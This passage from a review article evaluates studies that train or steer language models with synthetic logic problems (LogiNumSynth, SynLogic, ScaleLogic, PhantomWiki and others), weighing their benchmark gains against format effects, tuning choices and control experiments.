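| AbductionRules | 47.3 | 51.8 | 40.8 | 43.0 |
| RuleArena | 2.0 | 2.6 | 8.2 | 10.3 |

The most striking result is Qwen's 10.2-point gain on FOLIO, roughly 21 more problems out of 203. The gain is just over two standard errors if one treats the two scores as independent. The training exercises have numbers for answers, so the gain can't come from practice with the labels "true", "false" and "unknown". Such practice may explain some of the ALT results. But Llama solved only one more FOLIO problem after training than before.

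Llama's largest gain was on LogiQA, where its score rose 10.5 points, from 12.9% before training to 23.4% after. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the gain is weak evidence of better reasoning. Llama probably learned to give an answer that the scoring program could read.

RuleArena is the closest test of what the exercises teach, because its problems combine rules with arithmetic in questions about airline baggage fees, taxes and basketball trades. The two models gained 0.7 and 2.1 points on it, but each still failed nearly 90% or more of the problems. Liu and colleagues also built a way to score individual reasoning steps, but their results on outside benchmarks measure only final answers.

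All 28 scores rose, which is suspicious because many of the gains are under a point and random variation should have lowered a few scores. The training settings may explain this. Liu and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for each model and benchmark, used Recall Adam for only some benchmarks, and used each benchmark's validation problems during fine-tuning. The table therefore covers many differently tuned models, and no single model is known to have made all the gains in a column.

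Some of the learning rates are also extremely low. For Llama on MATH, SVAMP, MAWPS and AIME it was $8 \times 10^{-9}$, which is 2,500 times lower than for the 8B model in ALT. An Adam update normally moves a weight by no more than roughly the learning rate. With 5,000 exercises in batches of eight, one pass through the data takes 625 updates, so the total movement is at most about

$$625 \times 8 \times 10^{-9} = 5 \times 10^{-6}$$

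Liu and colleagues didn't publish the number of passes, but even ten passes would move each trained weight by only 0.00005. They also used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small additional matrices. A model changed this little should answer almost exactly as before. Because word choice in the tests was partly random, two runs of the same untrained model could differ by as much as some of these gains. The learning rate for Qwen on FOLIO was 25 times higher, so that improvement is more likely to be a real effect of training. Liu and colleagues used no second corpus and ran no ablation to show what caused it.

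### Results across the groups

FOLIO is the one benchmark that all four groups share with the ALT study. In every group's experiments, at least one model improved on it, by 2.4 to 10.2 points. The tests had only 140 to about 200 problems, so chance could explain most of these gains individually, but it is less likely to explain all of them. The choice of corpus also matters. ProofWriter lowered FOLIO scores in both experiments that used it for training, by 2.7 points for Jiang and colleagues and 13.6 for Qi and colleagues. Its narrow set of rules may not be the reason, since RuleTaker, which is just as narrow, raised the same Qwen2-7B's score by 5.6 points.

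ALT's gains in mathematics have held up less well. On GSM8K, ALT had raised the 8B LLaMA's score by 3.4 to 8.9 points. The seven older corpora, used one at a time, each raised Qwen2-7B's score by 0.6 to 2.7 points, and FLD added the least. LogiNumSynth added only 1.9 points for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and 0.5 for Qwen3-1.7B, even though its exercises include arithmetic. None of the four groups tested programming, so the evidence for ALT's surprising improvement in code still comes from the original study.

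In the table, gains are in percentage points. For Zhou and colleagues, they are measured against the untrained model's best score with ordinary prompts.

| Study | Training data | Model | Outside benchmarks | Gain | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Base mix and FLD | Qwen2-7B | Ten, covering logic, reading and mathematics | Average 0.7; FOLIO 6.6; MATH −0.3 | Base mix alone; other logic corpora |
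| Jiang and colleagues | Base mix and LogicPro | Qwen2-7B | The same ten | Average 8.1; FOLIO 7.1; MATH 0.7 | The same, plus explanations without the program's values |
| Zhou and colleagues | FLD and ProntoQA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | FOLIO, Multi-LogiEval | 2.4; 11.9 | Four styles of solution |
| Qi and colleagues | ProverQA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ProntoQA, ProofWriter, FOLIO | 8.8; 8.8; 5.0 | Training on ProofWriter or FOLIO |
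| Liu and colleagues | LogiNumSynth | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Six in mathematics, eight in logic and rule use | Mathematics average 1.2; FOLIO 0.5 | None beyond the untrained model; settings differ by benchmark |
| Liu and colleagues | LogiNumSynth | Qwen3-1.7B | The same 14 | Mathematics average 0.7; FOLIO 10.2 | The same |

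## 2025 to 2026: Reinforcement learning on generated logic problems

In the supervised studies, models learned to reproduce outputs they were given. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model receives only the problem and writes its own solutions, and a program rewards it when the final answer is correct.

### Learning without a proof to copy

The main studies of this kind use GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, or a variant of it called DAPO. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and solution $i$ gets a reward $R_i$, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The method then compares each solution with the rest of its group:

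$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\text{average reward}}{\text{standard deviation of the rewards}}$$

If two of eight solutions are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so $A_i$ is 1.73 for the correct solutions and −0.58 for the wrong ones. Training makes the words of the correct solutions more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight solutions are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves in some attempts but not all, and it is easier to adjust the difficulty with a generator than with a fixed set of exam questions.

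A model fine-tuned on FLDx2 has to learn the wording of the program's proofs as well as the logic. A model trained with reinforcement learning never sees these proofs, so it can't pick up their wording. It also learns from its own text, which should help it keep its usual way of answering. But the problems still come from templates, and the reward doesn't depend on the quality of the reasoning, so a correct answer reached through a lucky guess or a label cue gets the same reward as one reached through a valid proof.

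### SynLogic and its 35 kinds of puzzle

*SynLogic* (Liu, Fan et al., 2025) contains 35 kinds of puzzle, each with a program that checks the answers. A few, such as working out who is lying from a set of statements, resemble the exercises in FLD. Most, including Sudoku, Minesweeper, ciphers and bracket matching, require search, arithmetic or careful bookkeeping instead. None of the puzzles comes with a proof. *SynLogic* therefore tests the broader claim that generated puzzles in general, not just deduction exercises, improve reasoning.

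The team trained two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. A solution earned a reward only if its answer was correct and the working and answer were in separate marked sections. The table compares the trained models with the base models and with Alibaba's own instruction-tuned versions. Scores are percentages, and the prompts included no solved examples. KOR-Bench contains puzzles that depend little on outside knowledge, BBEH is a harder successor to BBH, and MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH. AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions.

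| Benchmark | 7B base | 7B SynLogic | 7B Instruct | 32B base | 32B SynLogic | 32B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KOR-Bench | 11.6 | 48.1 | 38.6 | 10.9 | 62.2 | 54.7 |
| BBH | 45.2 | 66.5 | 62.7 | 58.4 | 85.8 | 84.5 |
| BBEH | 3.8 | 8.0 | 12.4 | 3.3 | 25.5 | 17.5 |
| MATH-500 | 64.6 | 71.8 | 76.4 | 68.6 | 82.0 | 82.2 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0 | 55.0 | 52.5 | 45.0 | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.3 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 4.5 | 19.6 | 10.0 |

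The gains over the base models are very large, but they may partly reflect answer format, which the reward trains directly. Compared with the instruction-tuned models, which are a fairer baseline, the 32B SynLogic model scored no higher on MATH-500 or AMC. It did nearly twice as well on AIME, but that test has only 30 problems, so the gain is about three problems. The logic gains are partly near transfer, since the team took many of its puzzle types from BBH, BBEH and KOR-Bench, though it checked that no test problem appeared in the training data.

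A second experiment has a much better control. Liu, Fan and colleagues trained one copy of the 32B base model on 35,000 mathematics and 9,000 programming problems, and another on the same mix plus 17,000 SynLogic puzzles, for the same number of steps.

| Benchmark | Mathematics and code | With SynLogic added | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBEH | 18.5 | 28.6 | 10.1 |
| KOR-Bench | 58.6 | 65.0 | 6.4 |
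| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.5 | 40.7 | 1.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 34.5 | 35.8 | 1.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.2 | 57.5 | 2.3 |

Both copies had learned to lay out an answer and had practised reasoning at length, so neither habit can explain much of the difference between them. The remaining gains outside logic are small. The largest of the three, on GPQA-Diamond, amounts to about five more correct answers out of 198 and could be due to chance. The team took these results as strong evidence that the puzzles improve general reasoning, which seems to overstate them.

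If training drew evenly from the whole mix, puzzles made up about 28% of the second copy's training. It would then have practised far fewer mathematics and programming problems than the first copy, yet it did at least as well on both. The same pattern appeared in the 7B model when the team replaced half of the mathematics problems, or half of the programming problems, with puzzles.

### ScaleLogic and the five levels of expressiveness

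SynLogic mixes too many kinds of puzzle to show which features of a logic problem matter. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ScaleLogic, a generator that separately varies the depth of the proof and the expressiveness of the rules, meaning the range of logical words they can use.

Each problem has a list of facts and rules and four candidate conclusions, only one of which follows. Here is a small invented example with two candidates:

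- Alice is dovel.
- If Alice is dovel, Alice is krint.
- If Alice is krint, Alice is pulmo.
- Alice is wexar.
- If Alice is tobin, Alice is quemy.

The candidates are "Alice is pulmo" and "Alice is quemy". The program built a complete proof for each, then deleted "If Alice is wexar, Alice is tobin" from the second. At levels that allow "not", the program can also break a proof by adding or removing a "not". Every wrong candidate has a nearly complete proof, so the model has to follow the chain to find the break. The program uses random five-letter words and shuffles the facts and the candidates. A theorem prover confirmed the answers to all 1,000 problems sampled from each version of the task.

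The five levels are cumulative. The table gives an example, in ordinary words, of what each level adds. It also shows the gains on outside benchmarks for Qwen3-4B, another small Alibaba model. For the simplest level, the depth-12 column uses depth 16 because the model could already solve shallower problems.

| Level | A rule that it adds | Gain at depth 12 | Largest gain at any depth |
|---|---|---|---|
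| Implication only | If Alice is a cat, then Alice is a mammal | 0.49 | 2.61 |
| + Conjunction | If Alice is a vertebrate and has fur, then Alice is a mammal | 2.04 | 2.57 |
| + Negation | If Alice is a mammal, then Alice is not a bird | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| + Disjunction | If Alice is a pet, then Alice is a cat or a dog | 4.90 | 6.79 |
| + Quantification | If anyone is a cat, then they are a mammal | 8.10 | 10.66 |

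Even the richest level excludes proof by contradiction, which FLD allows. It is still much harder to learn than the simplest. The number of training steps $T$ that the model needed to reach 90% accuracy grew with depth $D$ roughly as

$$T \propto D^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ was 1.05 for the simplest level and 2.60 for the richest. Doubling the depth therefore doubled the training at the bottom of the scale and multiplied it by six at the top. The curves fit very well, but each covers only a limited range of depths, and Wang and colleagues warned against extending them further.

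Models also solved problems deeper than any they had trained on, as T5 did with the "if" rules in 2023, but their accuracy was no better than guessing at about three times the training depth.

### What improved outside logic

The outside average covers eight benchmarks: MATH-500, AMC, two years of AIME, Minerva and OlympiadBench (both advanced mathematics and science problems), GPQA-Diamond, and the science and engineering part of MMLU-Pro. None tests programming. Qwen3-4B averaged 49.39% on them before training.

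Richer problems take longer to learn, so a larger gain could come from more training. Wang and colleagues therefore compared models after about 100 steps each. The gain still rose at every level, from 2.32 points with implication alone to 6.33 with quantification. The implication-only model had trained for 80 steps and the quantification model for 98, but 18 extra steps can hardly explain a gain nearly three times as large.

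Three of the eight benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems each, and they account for over 60% of the 6.33-point gain. On the other five, the gain is 3.8 points with quantification and 1.4 with implication alone, so the gain with quantification is still larger. After 414 steps of training on the richest problems at depth 14, the model gained 7.3 points on the same five benchmarks. Its MATH-500 score rose from 83.9% to 91.5%, whereas ALT had barely changed scores on MATH.

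One MATH-500 problem shows what the improvement can look like. The task is to count the integers $k$ from −500 to 500 for which $\log(kx)=2\log(x+2)$ has exactly one real solution. Both the untrained and the trained model turned the equation into a quadratic and looked for values of $k$ that give a single root. The untrained model stopped there and answered 2. The trained model also checked for cases where the quadratic has two roots but the logarithms are defined for only one of them, and found that every negative $k$ qualifies. It reached the right answer, 501, in seven of eight attempts, while the untrained model never did. The team chose this example to illustrate its results, but a model could plausibly learn to check for hidden cases from logic problems full of "or".

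A somewhat larger model, Qwen3-8B, also improved, from 50.93% to 60.53%, after training on the richest problems. Both models belong to the same family, however, and it is unknown whether much larger models would benefit.

### The controls

Unlike ALT, ScaleLogic has three runs that control for answer format and for further training in general. All three use quantified problems up to depth 8, and each has either about the same number of training examples as the main reinforcement learning run or the same number of steps. The first uses supervised fine-tuning to train the model to reproduce correct, machine-checked proofs. The other two use reinforcement learning, but one rewards only layout and the other gives rewards at random. The table gives scores in percent, including those on two outside logic tests, the ordering puzzles from BBH and the grid puzzles from ZebraLogic.

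| Training | ScaleLogic problems | Eight outside benchmarks | BBH ordering puzzles | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.35 | 49.39 | 84.55 | 64.70 |
| Supervised, on correct proofs | 97.30 | 24.08 | 35.85 | 4.12 |
| Reward for layout only | 37.43 | 49.36 | 85.15 | 62.48 |
| Random reward | 32.17 | 48.06 | 84.02 | 61.52 |
| Reward for correct answers | 90.30 | 55.72 | 93.35 | 75.10 |

The two altered rewards are the best evidence in this literature against the format explanation. The reward for layout did not reproduce the gains outside the logic problems, as it should have if those gains came from learning to mark the final answer. The random reward did not help either, which suggests that training on a few hundred thousand solutions is not enough when the reward is uninformative.

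The layout control is a little weaker than it looks, because the model stops learning from a group of solutions once they all follow the layout and earn the same reward. Its answers still shrank from about 1,700 tokens to 900, so training did change the model, but it may have changed it less than it changed the model that learned to solve the problems.

These controls leave open another explanation. The model may have learned to work longer and check more cases because the problems were hard, a habit it might have learned from hard problems of any kind. Rewarding correct answers made the solutions longer, up to 5,600 tokens, while both altered rewards made them shorter, and writing more working tends to help on competition mathematics.

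A comparison with another generator, SATURN, supports this. Solving its puzzles means finding true or false values that satisfy a long list of "or" statements, which takes trial and error more than proof. With the same model and method, training on them raised the outside average by up to 4.76 points, three-quarters of ScaleLogic's gain from a similar amount of training. Deduction from rules therefore doesn't seem essential for most of the initial improvement. The choice of problem still matters, because deeper ScaleLogic problems produced larger gains and larger SATURN puzzles did not. Training the same model on hard arithmetic until its solutions were equally long would be a more direct test.

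Wang and colleagues also tested whether wording explained why richer levels were harder. They rewrote simple rules in richer language, as in "If Alice is dovel and True, then Alice is krint or False", which adds words but no logic. At depth 24, this raised the training needed from 20 steps to 25, whereas real conjunctions raised it to 95, so the difficulty came mainly from the logic. They measured only training time, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra words affect transfer.

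Finally, the team checked the trained model's reasoning, which had not counted toward the reward. In solutions with correct answers, 94.6% of the model's statements followed from the facts, and in 89.4% of those solutions the earlier statements supported the final answer, so the model was mostly not guessing. With about 50 statements per solution, a 5.4% error rate would leave only about 6% of solutions free of errors if the errors were spread evenly, but they probably cluster in the worst solutions.

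### Whether this conflicts with ALT

Supervised training on correct proofs improved LLaMA's performance in the ALT study but severely degraded Qwen3-4B's in this one. The two experiments differ in almost every way that could explain the opposite results.

| | ALT | ScaleLogic, supervised control | ScaleLogic, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | LLaMA-3.1 8B and 70B, base | Qwen3-4B, already instruction-tuned | The same |
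| Exercises | 100,000 from FLDx2, with about 50 rules and varied wording | 100,000 quantified problems with fixed templates | The same kind |
| Training text | Program's proofs and labels | Program's proofs and answers | Model's own solutions |
| Protection against forgetting | Recall Adam | None reported | None beyond a limit on each update |
| Solved examples in test prompts | Usually five | None | None |
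| Result in mathematics | 8B average from 39.6% to 43.2% | MATH-500 from 83.9% to 57.7% | MATH-500 from 83.9% to 88.2% |

The optimizer probably explains much of this result, since the 8B LLaMA also got much worse at mathematics after training on PARARULE-Plus without Recall Adam. The starting model matters as well. Unlike a base model, Qwen3-4B already had a settled way of answering questions that worked, and training on terse proofs could easily overwrite it. Solved examples in the test prompt might have restored it.

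The scores suggest that this is what happened. The supervised model scored 9.2% on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing among four options gives 25%. To score that far below chance, it must often have failed to give a usable answer, so its low score is weak evidence about whether it had learned a reasoning skill from the proofs. Such a collapse is also not inevitable. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an instruction-tuned Llama on FLD, its FOLIO score rose slightly.

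The results are compatible. The ScaleLogic control shows that plain supervised training on proofs can badly damage a model, and ALT shows that more careful supervised training can avoid this. To find out whether a model learns more from reinforcement learning or supervised training, someone would have to train the same model on the same exercises with each method, using Recall Adam in the supervised run.

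### Fictional people and real questions

In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested transfer to multi-hop questions, which are more ordinary than competition mathematics and require combining facts from several places. Their main training set, PhantomWiki, pairs short articles about 25 invented people with questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?" A program generates both the articles and the questions from templates. The team also trained models on generated arithmetic problems, family trees and puzzles about liars, with 10,000 problems from each source.

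They then tested the models on five sets of questions, most of them about real subjects from Wikipedia. Each prompt included the relevant passages and some irrelevant ones. Scores rose on all five sets, for every model and every training set. Training on PhantomWiki raised the scores of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, by 56% to 131% relative to its starting scores, some of which were very low. Training on real multi-hop questions raised scores even more.

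Kabra and colleagues argued that the models must have learned a general skill of combining facts, because the invented worlds share no facts with the real questions. The lack of shared facts does rule out the explanation that the models picked up useful facts in training, but it doesn't rule out format learning. A model can learn how to present an answer just as well from a story about invented people as from a true one.

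The team therefore ran a separate control that rewarded models only for putting the answer between the required markers. The table gives F1 scores, which measure the word overlap between a model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1. Each score has a standard error of 0.01 or 0.02.

| Model | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, layout reward | MuSiQue, before | MuSiQue, layout reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
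| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Format was clearly most of the last model's problem, as the team acknowledged. The team concluded that all of the transfer in the other models must come from combining facts, but the results don't quite support "all". Full training on the arithmetic problems raised Qwen3-1.7B's HotpotQA score from 0.59 to 0.67, and the layout reward alone raised it to 0.64. Given these margins of error, format might explain most of that gain or none of it. The evidence for the team's conclusion is much stronger for Qwen3-0.6B, which gained 0.12 from full training and only 0.02 from the layout reward.

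The control also tests only one part of format, the use of markers. If the correct answer is "Denver" and the model writes "city of Denver", it has used the markers properly but its F1 score is only 0.5. Unlike a reward for markers, a reward for correct answers discourages the extra words. Learning to answer briefly would raise scores on real questions without improving reasoning.

Two other findings make it unlikely that the gain was purely cosmetic. As training went on, the reasoning Qwen3-0.6B wrote out for real questions more often contained the correct intermediate answers, such as the friend's name before the nephew's. Longer reasoning could explain some of this increase because it mentions more names, but brief answers could not explain it. Models also improved on invented questions that had more steps than any in training.

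The team also compared the two kinds of training on the arithmetic problems. Supervised fine-tuning raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on them from 2% to 77%, compared with 65% for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning did better on HotpotQA, raising the model's score from 0.36 to 0.48, while supervised fine-tuning raised it to 0.40. Supervised training of Qwen3-1.7B lowered its HotpotQA score from 0.59 to 0.58. ScaleLogic also found that reinforcement learning transfers better, but the supervised models here lost little or nothing, which is another sign that the collapse of Qwen3-4B depended on the details of its training.

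### Steering a model without training it

Studying models' internals provides a different kind of evidence. If a language model uses separate internal mechanisms for synthetic proofs and exam questions, there is no obvious reason why training on one would help with the other. In *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, Fang, Thai and Lei (2026) looked for mechanisms that the two might share.

They gave a model the same proofs in English and in logical symbols, and recorded its activations, the lists of numbers that it computes for each token. They then used canonical correlation analysis, a statistical method that finds directions along which two sets of measurements rise and fall together. The 32 best-matched directions form a subspace that presumably reflects what the two versions have in common. As the model writes its chain of thought, the method pushes each activation $h$ at one layer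 further into that subspace:

$$h' = h + \lambda\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{Ph}{\lVert Ph\rVert}$$

Here $Ph$ is the part of $h$ that lies in the subspace, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. With $\lambda=0.08$, the push is 8% as long as the activation. None of the model's weights change.

Pushing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along a subspace found using only synthetic proofs about invented creatures raised its ReClor score from 53.4% to 56.6%. On LogiQA 2.0, it added 3.0 points to the multiple-choice score and 4.4 on a version in which the model judges whether a conclusion follows. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, barely changed, from 65.2% to 65.0%. This suggests the push helped with logic in particular rather than improving the model's answers in general.

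The evidence has some gaps. Fang and colleagues tested random steering directions only on the synthetic proofs, where they didn't help. They chose $\lambda$ for LogiQA using other LogiQA questions, and they counted an answer as wrong if the model hadn't finished within 1,024 tokens. On the synthetic problems, steering cut an average of nearly 10 steps from chains of thought that had previously led to wrong answers, so part of the improvement on exam questions may come from finishing in time. The subspace also isn't purely logical, since names and properties accounted for more of the activity in it than words such as "not" and "all".

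This experiment involved no training, but it suggests that a direction important for artificial proofs also matters for exam questions written by people, which transfer would require. It does not show whether training on a deduction corpus strengthens that direction. Measuring the same subspace before and after ALT or ScaleLogic training would help to answer that question.
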